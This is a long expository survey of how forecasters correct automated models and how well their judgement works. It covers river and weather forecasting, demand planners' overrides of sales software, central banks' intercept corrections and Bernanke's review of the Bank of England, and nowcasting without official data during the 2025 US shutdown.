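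River forecasters keep more exact records of their changes, because the software requires each modification to have a basin, a command and usually a date and value. A change to future conditions can also have an expiry date. Suppose a forecaster raises Tuesday's expected rainfall on Monday at noon and marks the change as valid at that time. When the model runs on Tuesday with newer observations, the software drops the part of the change that applies after Monday noon.

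Other rules in the manual could cause trouble. If two forecasters each multiply the same rainfall by 1.2, the software applies both changes and the total rises by 44 per cent. Saving the model's new state makes the effect of a temporary change permanent. Users are also supposed to delete modifications too old to reuse, and the command format has no field for explaining a change. Unless the office keeps a separate log, someone may later be unable to tell why the model's soil is so wet.

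The Weather Prediction Center's *Annual Mean Absolute Error Charts* provide a long-term record of the yearly accuracy of its temperature forecasts for three to five days ahead. They can show whether the forecasts are improving, but not which edits helped.

### Editing the National Blend of Models

The Weather Service now does much of its temperature forecasting with the National Blend of Models, which combines output from many weather models and statistical systems. According to *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Manikin and Rudack, 2026), the blend is the official gridded forecast for days four to seven across the contiguous United States, and the Weather Prediction Center makes only minor edits, in consultation with local offices. Through day three, local offices start from the blend and make their own edits. The Weather Service plans to pursue a national process for those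 days too.

This division fits the evidence reasonably well, since forecasters have done best on the first day. It would fit better if offices also edited sparingly in the short range and made large changes only on days with a clear fault or an extreme.

The blend corrects each model using its errors over roughly the past 60 to 120 days, and this correction can itself become an out-of-date input. Manikin and Rudack show that in the first heat wave of a season, the correction still came from late winter and spring and raised forecasts that were already hot. If the models had run 3 degrees too cool all spring and now predicted 101, the blend would forecast 104. A forecaster who recognises the stale correction can subtract some or all of the 3 degrees, ideally after checking how the models did in the first heat waves of past years.

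Some faults come from the blend's design. In one snowstorm, the single figure for total snowfall was above the 99th percentile of the blend's own range at 777 of 8,309 sites, because the system calculated the two separately. The National Weather Service's *Upgrade of National Blend of Models Guidance effective April 30, 2026* (2026) announced version 5.0, which derives most single figures from the range. This removes such errors, including at sites forecasters would not have had time to check.

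### The case for automatic data assimilation

The same argument applies to a model's starting conditions. If the snow map is old, it is best to update the map, so that hundreds of local forecasters don't each have to guess how it affects the forecast. Data assimilation does this automatically by combining the model's latest estimate with new observations, giving each a weight based on its likely error.

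Suppose a river model estimates a flow of 100 cubic metres per second, with a typical error of 20, and a gauge reads 150, with a typical error of 10. One common method, the Kalman filter, gives the gauge a weight of 20² / (20² + 10²), or 0.8. The new estimate is 140, and the program changes the model's soil moisture and other stored values to match. It applies the same rule to every basin at any hour, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

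Forecasters also can't adjust large numbers of predictions by hand. The National Water Model, an automated system that the National Weather Service (2021) runs every hour, predicts flow on more than 2.7 million stretches of river, too many for any staff to adjust one by one.

Assimilation works only as well as its observations and assumed errors allow. Suppose ice downstream has backed the river up, so that the gauge reads 150 when the true flow is 90. The filter still moves the estimate from 100 to 140, farther from the truth. A forecaster who knows about the ice can mark the reading as missing. Australia's automated wind forecasts had a similar problem when weather stations with instruments at non-standard heights distorted the analysis used to calibrate the forecasts. The filter can also adjust the wrong component, because a high river reading does not show whether the extra water came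 from rain or snow.

Assimilation should therefore handle routine corrections, which it makes faster and more consistently than people do. The case for manual correction is strongest where a forecaster knows that an observation is bad or that the situation has few precedents. Novak and colleagues draw much the same distinction for temperature and rain, where statistical corrections work best on errors that repeat and less well in unusual weather. They also cite the meteorologist Lance Bosart's warning that forecasters may lose the ability to recognise exceptions as automation handles the routine cases. The Mount Washington study is one attempt to preserve that skill by identifying the weather patterns behind the worst MOS errors on the mountain, so that new forecasters need not spend years learning them.

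## Which adjustments to company sales forecasts helped, and whether written reasons improve them

Companies forecast the sales of each product to decide how much to make, order and store. Software usually produces the first forecast by extending past sales, and staff called demand planners then review it. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, reports that 55.6 per cent of forecasts in practice combined a statistical method with human judgement. Planners may know of an event that the software cannot take into account, an advantage that a weather forecaster editing a good automated blend often lacks.

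### What the sales history leaves out

Many companies use exponential smoothing, which moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest sales figure. Suppose a product sells 1,000 cases a month until a supermarket that bought 300 of them stops stocking it. Sales fall to 700 at once, but if the fraction is 0.2, the software forecasts 1,000 cases for the first month without the supermarket, then 940, 892 and 854 for the next three.

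A planner who knows about the supermarket can subtract 300 cases immediately. Rerunning the software wouldn't help, because its only input is past sales and those don't yet show the loss. In the following months the lower sales enter the history, so the planner has to reduce the adjustment to 240, 192 and then 154 cases to avoid counting part of the loss twice.

Losing a customer is much like Meehl's broken leg example, because the planner can easily verify the loss and its effect on sales is fairly clear. For a promotion, the planner knows the dates but has to guess how many extra cases it will sell.

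### Measuring whether a change helped

Forecast value added is the error of the model's forecast minus the error of the adjusted forecast. A positive value means the planner improved the forecast. The last case in this table comes from *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), and the others are invented.

| Case | Model | Adjusted | Actual sales | Model's error | Adjusted error | Value added |
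|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost customer | 600 | 450 | 430 | 170 | 20 | +150 |
| Promotion, increase too small | 600 | 650 | 720 | 120 | 70 | +50 |
| Promotion, increase too large | 600 | 700 | 640 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Increase when sales fell short | 600 | 650 | 580 | 20 | 70 | −50 |

A change improves the forecast only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size needed. An increase that is too small therefore still helps, but one that is too large can do harm even when sales rise. The average value added here is 32.5 units, so these changes look worthwhile as a group, but the average would have been 50 without the two harmful increases.

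Analysts usually express each error as a percentage of actual sales so that they can compare products with different sales volumes. In the last case, the model's forecast was off by 3 per cent and the planner's by 12 per cent.

### Results from four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and compared the software's forecasts and the planners' final forecasts with actual sales. The planners' changes improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Decreases were much more likely to help than increases.

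An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives detailed figures for 66,068 one-period-ahead forecasts of 1,536 products. Planners at three manufacturers, which forecast monthly, changed 63 per cent of the forecasts for medicines, 92 per cent for food and 61 per cent for household products. The fourth company, a retailer that forecast weekly, changed 14 per cent of forecasts in one product group and 8 per cent in another. At each company, staff from departments such as sales, marketing and production agreed the final figures at a meeting.

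The researchers measured the median percentage error and the average percentage error after removing the most extreme cases. These are the results for the forecasts that planners changed.

| Change | Number | Average error, model → adjusted | Median error, model → adjusted | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, increases | 4,013 | 29.1 → 39.6 | 20.2 → 17.6 | 34.4 |
| Manufacturers, decreases | 3,392 | 46.9 → 26.6 | 20.7 → 15.7 | 28.3 |
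| Retailer, increases | 3,049 | 32.1 → 64.9 | 21.2 → 43.2 | 50.6 |
| Retailer, decreases | 2,409 | 40.9 → 28.5 | 25.0 → 20.9 | 20.5 |

At the manufacturers, the planners' changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, and all of that gain came from changes that lowered forecasts. Changes that raised forecasts reduced the median error but increased the average, so a typical increase helped slightly while a few bad ones made the error much larger. At the retailer, the changes overall raised the average error by about 13 points.

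Fildes and Goodwin say that if the manufacturers had banned upward changes to forecasts and kept downward ones, the planners' changes would have improved accuracy by more than 20 points. That figure appears to be the gain on the downward changes alone. Averaged over all the forecasts the planners changed, the gain would be about 9 points, still more than double the gain they achieved.

Some of these gains reflect poor software. At the retailer, repeating last week's sales beat the software's forecast in every group, and it beat the planners' final forecast too. None of the companies had tuned its software for the best results. A planner could therefore improve the forecast by correcting an ordinary fault in the model, without knowing anything special about the market.

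Results from other companies are also mixed. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that changes improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of products. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) gives the range across those datasets as 16.5 to 84.4 per cent. Decreases again did better than increases, particularly large decreases. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, although using that information is the main reason for having them review the forecasts.

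### Why increases did worse than decreases

When manufacturers' planners raised the software's sales forecast, they were often right that it was too low, but they raised it too much. The software's forecast had typically been about 10 per cent too low, and theirs was about 9 per cent too high. When they lowered the forecast, the software's had been 14 per cent too high and theirs was only 2 per cent too low.

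Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference to optimism. Planners estimating the effect of a promotion or a price cut hear from enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast in the period after a wrong-direction change, whether up or down, 43 per cent of those increases were also in the wrong direction. The researchers reasoned that few changes in that following period should have been wrong if planners had merely expected the extra sales too early.

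Financial targets can also influence adjustments. In the 2018 MIT thesis *Effect of Override Size on Forecast Value Add*, Baker says that large increases often bring a forecast into line with what the company hopes to earn, while managers examine decreases more closely. Other motives can raise or lower a forecast. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) mentions adjusting a forecast to please colleagues, and sandbagging, which means setting a low forecast that will be easy to beat.

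Some planners were also forecasting the wrong quantity. A planner at the retailer might raise a forecast from 500 units to 550 because 550 would be enough stock for all but the busiest weeks. That may be a sensible stock level, but it is a poor estimate of the most likely sales, and this practice accounts for much of the retailer's bad result. The company should have forecast 500 and added the 50 as a separate safety margin.

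People find this separation hard even when asked to make it. Fahimnia and colleagues had 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, predict sales of products with different service-level targets. A target of 98.5 per cent, for example, means that the company wants enough stock to meet all demand 98.5 per cent of the time. The target doesn't affect what customers will buy, yet during promotions participants forecast too high more often when the target was high. In earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, targets influenced forecasts even when people were told to predict the most likely demand and had an incentive to be accurate.

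Measuring error as a percentage of sales exaggerates the contrast between increases and decreases. Forecasting 300 units and selling 100 gives an error of 200 per cent, while forecasting 100 and selling 300 gives 67 per cent, though both forecasts miss by 200 units. An excessive increase can therefore raise the average error far more than an excessive decrease. The median error and the share of changes in the wrong direction are less sensitive to this, and at the manufacturers the gap is smaller on both measures.

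A forecast can also influence the sales it predicts. A company that lowers its forecast may stock less, and then it can't sell more than it stocked even if customers want more, so the decrease looks correct. But interviewees in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) said a low forecast can also lead a marketing team to spend months on a campaign to raise demand. If the campaign works, the forecast will look too low, even if it was reasonable at the time.

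The four-company data can't be used to separate these causes, because there is no reliable record of why planners made each change. The researchers used the size of a change to judge how good the planner's information was, assuming that people make large changes only when they feel sure. That is plausible, but a large increase may equally reflect an ambitious sales target.

### When a small change is worth making

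Many of the changes were tiny. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that planners sometimes altered a forecast just to show they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people at review meetings tend to adjust more of the forecasts presented early, before they tire.

Small adjustments were also less likely than large ones to be in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' increases, 55 per cent of the smaller half were in the right direction, compared with 74 per cent of the larger half. For decreases, the figures were 63 and 79 per cent. Only 36 per cent of the retailer's smaller increases were in the right direction.

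However, good judgement can also produce a figure of 55 per cent. Suppose a product's sales typically land 100 units above or below the forecast for reasons nobody can foresee, and a planner knows that a small event will add 10. If the unforeseeable part follows a bell curve, sales will exceed the software's forecast only 54 per cent of the time. Adding the 10 units is correct, but it reduces the average error only from 80.2 to 79.8. If the event adds 100 units instead, sales will exceed the forecast 84 per cent of the time, and the correct adjustment will reduce the average error from about 117 to 80, about ninety times the reduction for the smaller event.

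Banning small changes to forecasts does little to improve accuracy. Fildes and colleagues tested this on a later part of the data by removing the smaller half of planners' changes. The average error on forecasts that the manufacturers had lowered rose from 29.8 to 36.0 per cent, because most of their small decreases were in the right direction. The median error barely changed. A better argument against small changes is the time they take. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of its managers' time.

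Baker's method for screening overrides compares each one with the normal variation in sales. It removes the trend and seasonal pattern from the sales history, then divides the proposed change by the typical size of the irregular movements that remain. An increase of 50 units scores 2.5 for a product whose sales normally vary by 20 units, but 0.5 for one whose sales vary by 100. Managers can then focus on the first override rather than the second.

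In a study of 703 overrides at a sporting goods retailer, Baker combined this score with the direction of the change and the software's past accuracy. The resulting rule correctly predicted about 80 per cent of the time whether an override would add enough value to pass a chosen threshold. How useful that is depends on how many overrides miss the threshold. If 70 in 100 miss it, rejecting every override would be right 70 per cent of the time.

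In *Experts' Stated Behavior*, a survey of 42 forecasters at one company, respondents said they felt a need to make more adjustments when past sales had fluctuated a lot. Real events may have caused some of those fluctuations, but adjusting for a given piece of news is less likely to improve the forecast when a product's sales are more erratic.

### Requiring a request or a reason

Paul Goodwin, one of the researchers in the four-company study, had earlier tested ways to discourage needless changes. His experiment, reported in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (Goodwin, 2000), used series with a regular pattern that special events sometimes disturbed. People knew about these events in advance, so they had good reason to change some forecasts and leave others alone. Previous research had found that people altered reliable forecasts and ignored the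 statistical forecast when it would have been a good starting point for an adjustment.

Goodwin tried three remedies. The first made the statistical forecast the default, so people had to request a change explicitly. The second required them to record a reason for any change. The third asked them for the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast. Requiring an explicit request or a written reason led people to make better use of the statistical forecast, and their accuracy improved. Asking for the size of the adjustment was less successful.

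This is direct evidence that requiring a reason can help. But the explicit request also worked without requiring an explanation, so some of the benefit may come from the extra effort, which gives people a chance to drop a change that isn't worth the trouble. If so, the requirement will lose its effect once planners can satisfy it by typing the same few words each time.

Few companies seem to have properly tried recording the reasons for their adjustments. In a survey of 149 forecasters that Fildes and Goodwin describe, 69 per cent of companies claimed to record them, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Three of the four had software with a space for notes, but planners used it only occasionally and could not explain past changes from their notes when the researchers asked.

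A written justification is no guarantee of a good override either, as the results for American probation officers showed.

### Explanations that anyone can check

People can easily find a reason for a change they already want to make. Fildes and Goodwin imagine planners who explain a jump in sales by saying that customers stocked up before a price rise. When told that customers didn't do this the year before, the planners blame high interest rates that year. Both explanations could be true, but being able to explain either outcome afterwards doesn't help the planners predict the next one.

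A written reason can make a poor change more persuasive. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* describes research in which people favoured adjusted forecasts over purely statistical ones, especially when a human explanation accompanied them. Extra background information can reduce accuracy when its value is unclear, according to Fahimnia and colleagues' summary of a study by Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal. That study, *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, examined whether reports from different departments distract forecasters from the average effect of past promotions.

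The remedy is to ask for a reason that could later prove wrong. "Demand looks strong" fits almost any result. A planner might instead write that a supermarket chain has confirmed a two-week promotion in March, that its last three promotions sold 80, 95 and 110 extra cases, and that the forecast therefore includes 95 extra for March and none for April. A colleague can confirm the booking before the forecast goes out and compare the 95 cases with the result afterwards. The planner may have wanted to raise the forecast anyway, but past promotions now limit the increase.

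Structured methods of this kind have done well in small trials. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) describes work by Marmier and Cheikhrouhou, who guided forecasters through the expected effects of particular events. In two case studies, the resulting forecasts were more accurate than both unaided adjustments and the statistical forecasts alone. The improvement may come more from structuring the estimate than from writing it down.

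Listing each cause separately also helps prevent double counting. Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence warn that a forecast may pass through several departments and be adjusted more than once for the same reason. If sales adds 95 cases for the March promotion and marketing then adds another 95, a reviewer can't spot the mistake from the total alone, but can if the two adjustments are listed separately under the same promotion.

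A company with records of past promotions can include their effects in the statistical model. Planners would then need to adjust only for anything unusual about the next promotion. Fahimnia and colleagues cite an experiment by De Baets and Harvey in which people received statistical forecasts that fully allowed for promotions. Their biases almost disappeared and their random errors fell by 20 per cent.

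Some newer designs build a record of overrides into the forecasting system. In *Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposed system for forecasting drug sales, each adjustment includes the new value, the reason, the evidence, the author and the time. The software also keeps the original forecast, so a company can later calculate how much the adjustment improved accuracy. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), an AI language model revises forecasts using only a set of permitted actions, each of which must also have supporting evidence. *Phorecaster365* presents a design, not a trial, so it does not show whether keeping such a record makes planners more accurate.

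### Correcting planners' habitual errors

Showing planners their results may not be enough to change their behaviour. Fildes and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making needless adjustments even though a display showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

A company can instead use the record to correct the size of future changes. Fildes and colleagues estimated from the manufacturers' past forecasts that the best forecast would keep about 45 per cent of an increase and 99 per cent of a decrease. Suppose the software forecasts 1,000 units. If a planner raises that to 1,200, the corrected forecast is about 1,077. If the planner lowers it to 800, the corrected forecast is about 797.

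The researchers then tried this correction on later data. For the manufacturers' increases, it reduced the average error from 42.5 to 32.9 per cent. The software alone had an error of 32.3 per cent, so by this measure the correction only brought the forecasts back to about the software's accuracy. The correction reduced the median error from the planners' 21.7 per cent to 18.9, which was also lower than the software's 21.0. The 2025 reanalysis also found that correcting adjusted forecasts for bias improved them.

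Such a rule works only while planners keep making the same errors. Fildes and colleagues warn that automatic correction may make planners less careful or lead them to distort their figures in advance. For example, a planner who expects the company to halve any increase can enter twice the increase they think is right.

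## How central banks adjust their models and record their judgement

A change in interest rates takes a year or more to have its full effect, so central banks have to set rates based on where they expect inflation to go. Most of them start from an economic model, a set of equations for quantities such as wages, prices and spending, and then adjust it using judgement. Economists often change one equation inside the model so that the change carries through to the other equations, whereas a company's planner usually changes only the final sales figure.

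### Correcting an equation that has missed

The usual tool is the intercept correction, or add factor, which adjusts an equation's constant, like the 0.70 in the petrol model. When an equation's recent forecasts have been wrong, the forecaster adds part of the error to the constant for the next few quarters. Suppose an equation predicted that GDP, the economy's total output, grew 0.3 per cent last quarter, and the statistical office reports 0.9. The error is 0.6 percentage points, and the forecaster has to decide how much of it to add to the forecasts for this quarter and the next.

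When data are late, forecasters should correct the model's output before the quarter is over. A quarterly model can't use two months of price data or yesterday's interest rates, but a forecaster can use them to make a nowcast, an estimate for the current quarter, and treat the difference between it and the model's figure as a provisional estimate of the model's error. The Bank of England does something similar, according to a review it requested from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Its staff estimate the current and the following quarter from recent data, short-term forecasts and judgement, and then make the full forecast match those estimates (Bernanke, 2024, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*). When official figures stop altogether, as some American ones did in 2025, forecasters have less data for a nowcast.

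Revised data can make an existing correction out of date. If a model predicted growth of 0.3 and the statistical office later lowers its growth figure from 0.9 to 0.5, the model's error shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2. The forecaster should rerun the model on the revised data and replace the old correction with one based on 0.2, to avoid double counting.

Past vintages sometimes show which way a revision is likely to go. If first estimates far above the model's figure have usually been revised part of the way back towards it, the forecaster should discount the next such estimate. If revisions have gone up as often as down, whatever the first estimate was, the forecaster has no reason to discount it.

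### How much of a miss to carry over

Let the miss *D* be the sum of a signal *S*, which lasts for a while, and noise *N*, which affects only one quarter. Noise includes measurement error and one-off events such as a strike. Assume that *S* and *N* are unrelated and that each averages zero over time, and write *V* for the variance of each, which is the average of its squared values.

The forecaster sees only *D* and needs the fraction *k* of it that best estimates the signal. The average squared error of this estimate is

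(1 − *k*)² × *V*(*S*) + *k*² × *V*(*N*)

and it is smallest when

*k* = *V*(*S*) / (*V*(*S*) + *V*(*N*))

This fraction is the signal share. If a fraction *p* of the signal survives each quarter, called its persistence, then *p* to the power *h* survives after *h* quarters. So

carry-over share at horizon *h* = *k* × *p*^*h*

If the miss is 0.6 points and the signal share is two thirds, the best estimate of the signal is 0.4 points. If half of the signal persists from one quarter to the next, the correction is 0.2 points next quarter and 0.1 the quarter after. When the Hurricane Center shifts an old track, it in effect sets both fractions to 1.

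Forecasters can estimate both the persistence and the signal share from past misses. Suppose that, on average, a third of a miss remained one quarter later and a sixth remained two quarters later. Dividing the sixth by the third gives a persistence of one half, and dividing the third by one half gives a signal share of two thirds.

These corrections are the total changes to the forecast, and the forecaster may need to enter smaller amounts in the equation. If this quarter's growth affects next quarter's with a weight of 0.4, a correction of 0.2 this quarter already raises next quarter's forecast by 0.08. Entering another 0.02 for next quarter brings its total correction to 0.1.

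### What it costs to correct for noise

If the miss is pure noise, the right correction is zero. A forecaster who carries it over in full makes an error next quarter equal to the new noise minus the old noise. The two are unrelated, so their variances add and the error variance doubles. An equation that is typically off by 0.3 points is then off by about 0.42. Carrying over a third of the noise raises the variance by only a ninth.

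Suppose the equation has shifted permanently by an amount *m*, and the noise has variance *V*. The average squared error is *m*² + *V* without a correction and 2*V* with a full correction, so a full correction helps only if the shift is larger than the equation's typical error. Averaging the last four misses reduces the 2*V* to 1.25*V*, but only if the shift happened at least four quarters ago, because otherwise the average includes misses from before the shift.

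In *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, Clements and Hendry (1996) tested this trade-off on a model of British wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated it on data up to the end of 1979 and forecast 1980 to early 1993. The model kept pulling its forecasts back towards a long-run relationship between the three, but that relationship seems to have changed after the recession and the new economic policies of the early 1980s.

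The table shows the typical error in the forecast level of wages, in per cent, calculated from the average errors and standard deviations that Clements and Hendry report. In the two corrected versions, they added the same correction in every quarter of the forecast. The last column is for a simpler model of growth rates, with no long-run relationship or correction.

| Quarters ahead | Uncorrected | Corrected by latest miss | Corrected by average of last four | Growth-rate model |
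|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 7.5 |

Eight quarters ahead, the uncorrected forecasts of wages were about 7 per cent too high on average. Correcting them by the latest miss reduced this bias to 2.5 per cent but nearly doubled the spread of the errors, so the forecasts became slightly worse overall. Adding a chance miss of 1 per cent to wage growth once does little harm, but adding it every quarter for two years changes the forecast level of wages by about 8 per cent, before the rest of the model responds. Correcting by the average of four misses removed almost as much bias and increased the spread far less.

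### Whether judgement improved the forecasts

Those corrections followed fixed rules, but professional forecasters also use judgement. The best evidence on what judgement adds comes from a 1990 article in the *New England Economic Review* by McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Four prominent American forecasters gave him their published forecasts and the figures their models had produced before they applied judgement. Those figures had already been corrected for recent errors by a fixed rule, so he measured what judgement added to an automatic intercept correction.

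Judgement improved 62 per cent of the 841 forecasts for one quarter ahead. The table gives the percentage improved for some of the 21 quantities. GNP (gross national product) is similar to GDP.

| Quantity | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term interest rates | 90 | 77 | 60 |
| Consumer prices | 76 | 72 | 61 |
| Corporate profits | 74 | 56 | 75 |
| Unemployment | 60 | 48 | 50 |
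| Real GNP | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Change in business inventories | 46 | 40 | 48 |
| Imports | 36 | 28 | 44 |
| All 21 quantities | 62 | 57 | 58 |

Judgement improved interest rate forecasts most, because forecasters could look up current figures that their quarterly models lacked. It made forecasts of imports and inventories worse, and for these forecasters had few reliable current figures. The Allegheny hotline results fit this pattern. Corporate profits are an exception, because judgement improved those forecasts even though the data arrive late.

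A high success rate can hide a few very bad adjustments, as it did when manufacturers revised sales forecasts upward. McNees therefore also compared root mean squared errors, which give large misses extra weight. Judgement lowered these errors in 54 of 71 combinations of forecaster and quantity.

The forecasters still tended to adjust too much. About 26 per cent of the changes went in the wrong direction, and another 11 per cent went in the right direction but so far that accuracy fell. McNees calculated what fraction of each forecaster's usual adjustment would have worked best. In 32 cases the fraction was clearly below 1, and in 13 it was clearly above 1, though he used a loose statistical test.

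The 841 forecasts are also weaker evidence than 841 separate tests of judgement would be. They cover only three years, with 11 to 13 one-quarter-ahead forecasts of each quantity, and forecasts of GNP, consumption and profits for the same quarter tend to be right or wrong together.

British studies had even less data. D. S. Turner's 1990 study and others examined the corrections that the main British modelling teams had made. Clements and Hendry note that such studies typically covered fewer than three forecasts, which is too few to tell good judgement from luck.

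Later work by Franses and a co-author is less favourable to judgement. Bernardi (2017), in *Benchmarking Judgmentally Adjusted Forecasts (Digest Summary)*, reports that they studied International Monetary Fund forecasts of American and Dutch GDP growth and found that experts' adjustments helped in about one in four quarters, mostly during recoveries. The sample was small. Because forecasters often don't disclose their adjustments, the researchers compared the published forecasts with their own benchmarks. McNees had the models' output, so his comparison is more direct. He advised forecasters and their users to track both the adjusted and the unadjusted figures.

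### What Bernanke found at the Bank of England

Bernanke's review followed very large forecasting errors. The Bank's typical error in forecasting inflation a year ahead rose from 0.64 points in 2015–19 to 4.60 points between spring 2021 and autumn 2023. But the average of outside forecasters had similar errors of 0.62 and 4.67 points. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks. The published forecasts combine the Bank's models and judgements, so these comparisons can't show whether the judgements improved on the models.

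Bernanke was more critical of the models themselves. The main one, COMPASS, assumed that people always expect inflation to return to 2 per cent in the long run, and its forecasts tended to show the economy returning to normal too quickly. Staff used it mostly to combine the results of other models with human judgement and to keep the totals consistent, and no longer used it to predict the effects of interest rates. Preparing each quarter's forecast left them too little time to test and re-estimate many of the models.

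Staff had a database of several million series, usually updated on time, but the software for loading and retrieving the data was seriously out of date. They often had to move one model's results into another by hand. When rerunning a model takes that much work, forecasters have more reason to adjust its output instead.

Staff and policymakers applied judgement at every stage of the forecast. Staff made adjustments first, and then the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee, who set interest rates, added their own. For example, members came to believe that inflation was raising wages by more, and for longer, than the models implied, so they changed the forecasts of wages and inflation. Each round started from the previous forecast, and new judgements were usually added to the old ones. Staff recorded these changes, but the system made it hard to work out afterwards how much each had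 contributed to an error.

By convention, the Bank also based forecasts on some inputs that it had reason to think were wrong. In February 2021, the government was widely expected to extend the furlough scheme, which helped pay workers whose jobs the pandemic had interrupted. The Bank's forecast that month left out an extension because the government had not yet announced one. The government announced one soon afterwards, and unemployment turned out lower than the Bank had forecast.

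A committee that disagrees with an assumption could offset it with a judgemental adjustment. Bernanke saw a serious drawback to this when the assumption is the path of interest rates, because it would mislead investors about which path the committee thought it needed. He preferred that the committee state its disagreement openly and publish alternative scenarios, which are forecasts made under different assumptions.

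### What Bernanke recommended and what the Bank changed

Among his 12 recommendations, Bernanke urged the Bank to finish modernising its data software, so that figures come with their sources and feed into the models automatically where possible. He also wanted the Bank to have dedicated staff maintain and re-estimate the models, and to replace COMPASS or at least overhaul it thoroughly. He said staff should regularly report large forecast errors and their causes, and examine any quantity whose forecast consistently depends more on judgement than on a model.

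Staff can look for those causes by rerunning old forecasts. Suppose the Bank forecast inflation of 2.5 per cent, including 0.4 points of judgement, and inflation turned out to be 5 per cent. Staff rerun the forecast with the actual energy prices and get 4 per cent, so the energy assumption explains 1.5 points of the 2.5-point error. Without the judgement, the rerun gives 3.6 per cent. The model was therefore 1.4 points too low, and the judgement corrected 0.4 points of that. To do this properly, staff need to have kept the original model, the list of judgements and the data vintage they used at the time, because using revised data would partly test a different forecast.

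The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations. It later set out plans that Dojan describes as its largest reform since 1997 (*Bank of England to embark on largest reform since gaining independence*).

By January 2026 the Bank of England had a new publication, the *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which evaluates past forecasts and cites Bernanke's recommendation that staff highlight significant errors and their sources. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, describes the Bank's new approach to evaluation. It belongs to a series in which staff document the Bank's models and methods and invite comment.

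In its annual report, the Bank of England (2026) said it was giving scenarios more prominence, had made good progress, and planned more changes for the following year. So far, the changes are mainly in how the Bank examines and explains its forecasts. It will take several more years of results to show whether they make the forecasts more accurate.

### Do repeated corrections hide a broken model?

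Intercept corrections can keep a bad equation in use, because each one brings the forecast closer to recent data and so reduces the pressure to repair the equation. Bernanke warned that a continuing need for such adjustments may be a sign of a faulty model or of a mistaken view of the economy. The British wage forecasts support him. At two and three years ahead, the growth-rate model with no corrections was more accurate than the best-corrected version of the other model. Hendry, who helped develop the case for corrections, also criticised the Bank. In *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, Hendry and Muellbauer (2024) wrote that Bernanke's diplomatic language exposed deep-seated failings there, and they identified a few more.

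Forecasters can use a log of their corrections to spot an equation that needs re-estimating. Suppose a forecaster adds 0.4 points to wage growth and expects half of the correction to fade each quarter. Without fresh news, the next entry should be 0.2. If the log instead shows 0.4 for six quarters in a row, the forecaster has added back 0.2 points five times, as if there had been upward news each quarter. Real news would sometimes point down, so the shift is probably permanent, and the forecaster should re-estimate the equation to include it.

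Counting how many corrections have the same sign is a weaker test, because even a sound correction keeps its sign while it fades. Comparing each new entry with what should have been left of the last one is more useful. As with planners' sales adjustments, forecasters can make this comparison only if the log lists each judgement separately. A review date for each entry would also help, like the expiry dates in the river forecasters' software.

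A log of judgements improves a model only if someone has the time to study the entries and the authority to change the model. The Bank's staff recorded judgements from round to round, but the models were still not adequately maintained. Bernanke proposed that staff and committee members meet routinely to decide whether a model needs changing, which addresses this problem more directly than a better log would.

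## How US growth and inflation forecasts coped without new data in 2025

In autumn 2025, people forecasting the American economy lost many of their inputs at once. The federal government's funding lapsed on 1 October, and until 12 November most of its statisticians could neither collect nor publish data. Some figures came out weeks late, and others will never be produced. October has no official unemployment rate because officials did not run the household survey that supplies it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2025 (FY2026) Government Shutdown* (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2025), which compiles GDP, cancelled its October estimate of third-quarter growth and replaced the usual three estimates with two, in December and January.

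### How a nowcast handles a missing release

GDPNow is a model that the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs to nowcast each quarter's growth. It forecasts 13 components of GDP and adds them up. For each component, equations relate the figure BEA will publish to monthly data that arrive earlier. Patrick Higgins created the model. Higgins (2025), in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*, gives the equation for investment in business structures other than mines and wells, with growth in per cent at an annual rate:

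growth in investment = 0.95 + 0.97 × growth in construction spending

In early October the construction data ran only to July, because the release due on 1 October hadn't come out. GDPNow projects missing months from a dynamic factor, an index of the shared movement in many monthly series. Suppose July's figure and the projections imply a 3 per cent fall in construction spending. GDPNow's equation then gives a fall of about 2 per cent in investment in business structures. These structures make up about 3 per cent of GDP, so even if the projection is 10 points off, the estimate of GDP growth changes by no more than about 0.3 points.

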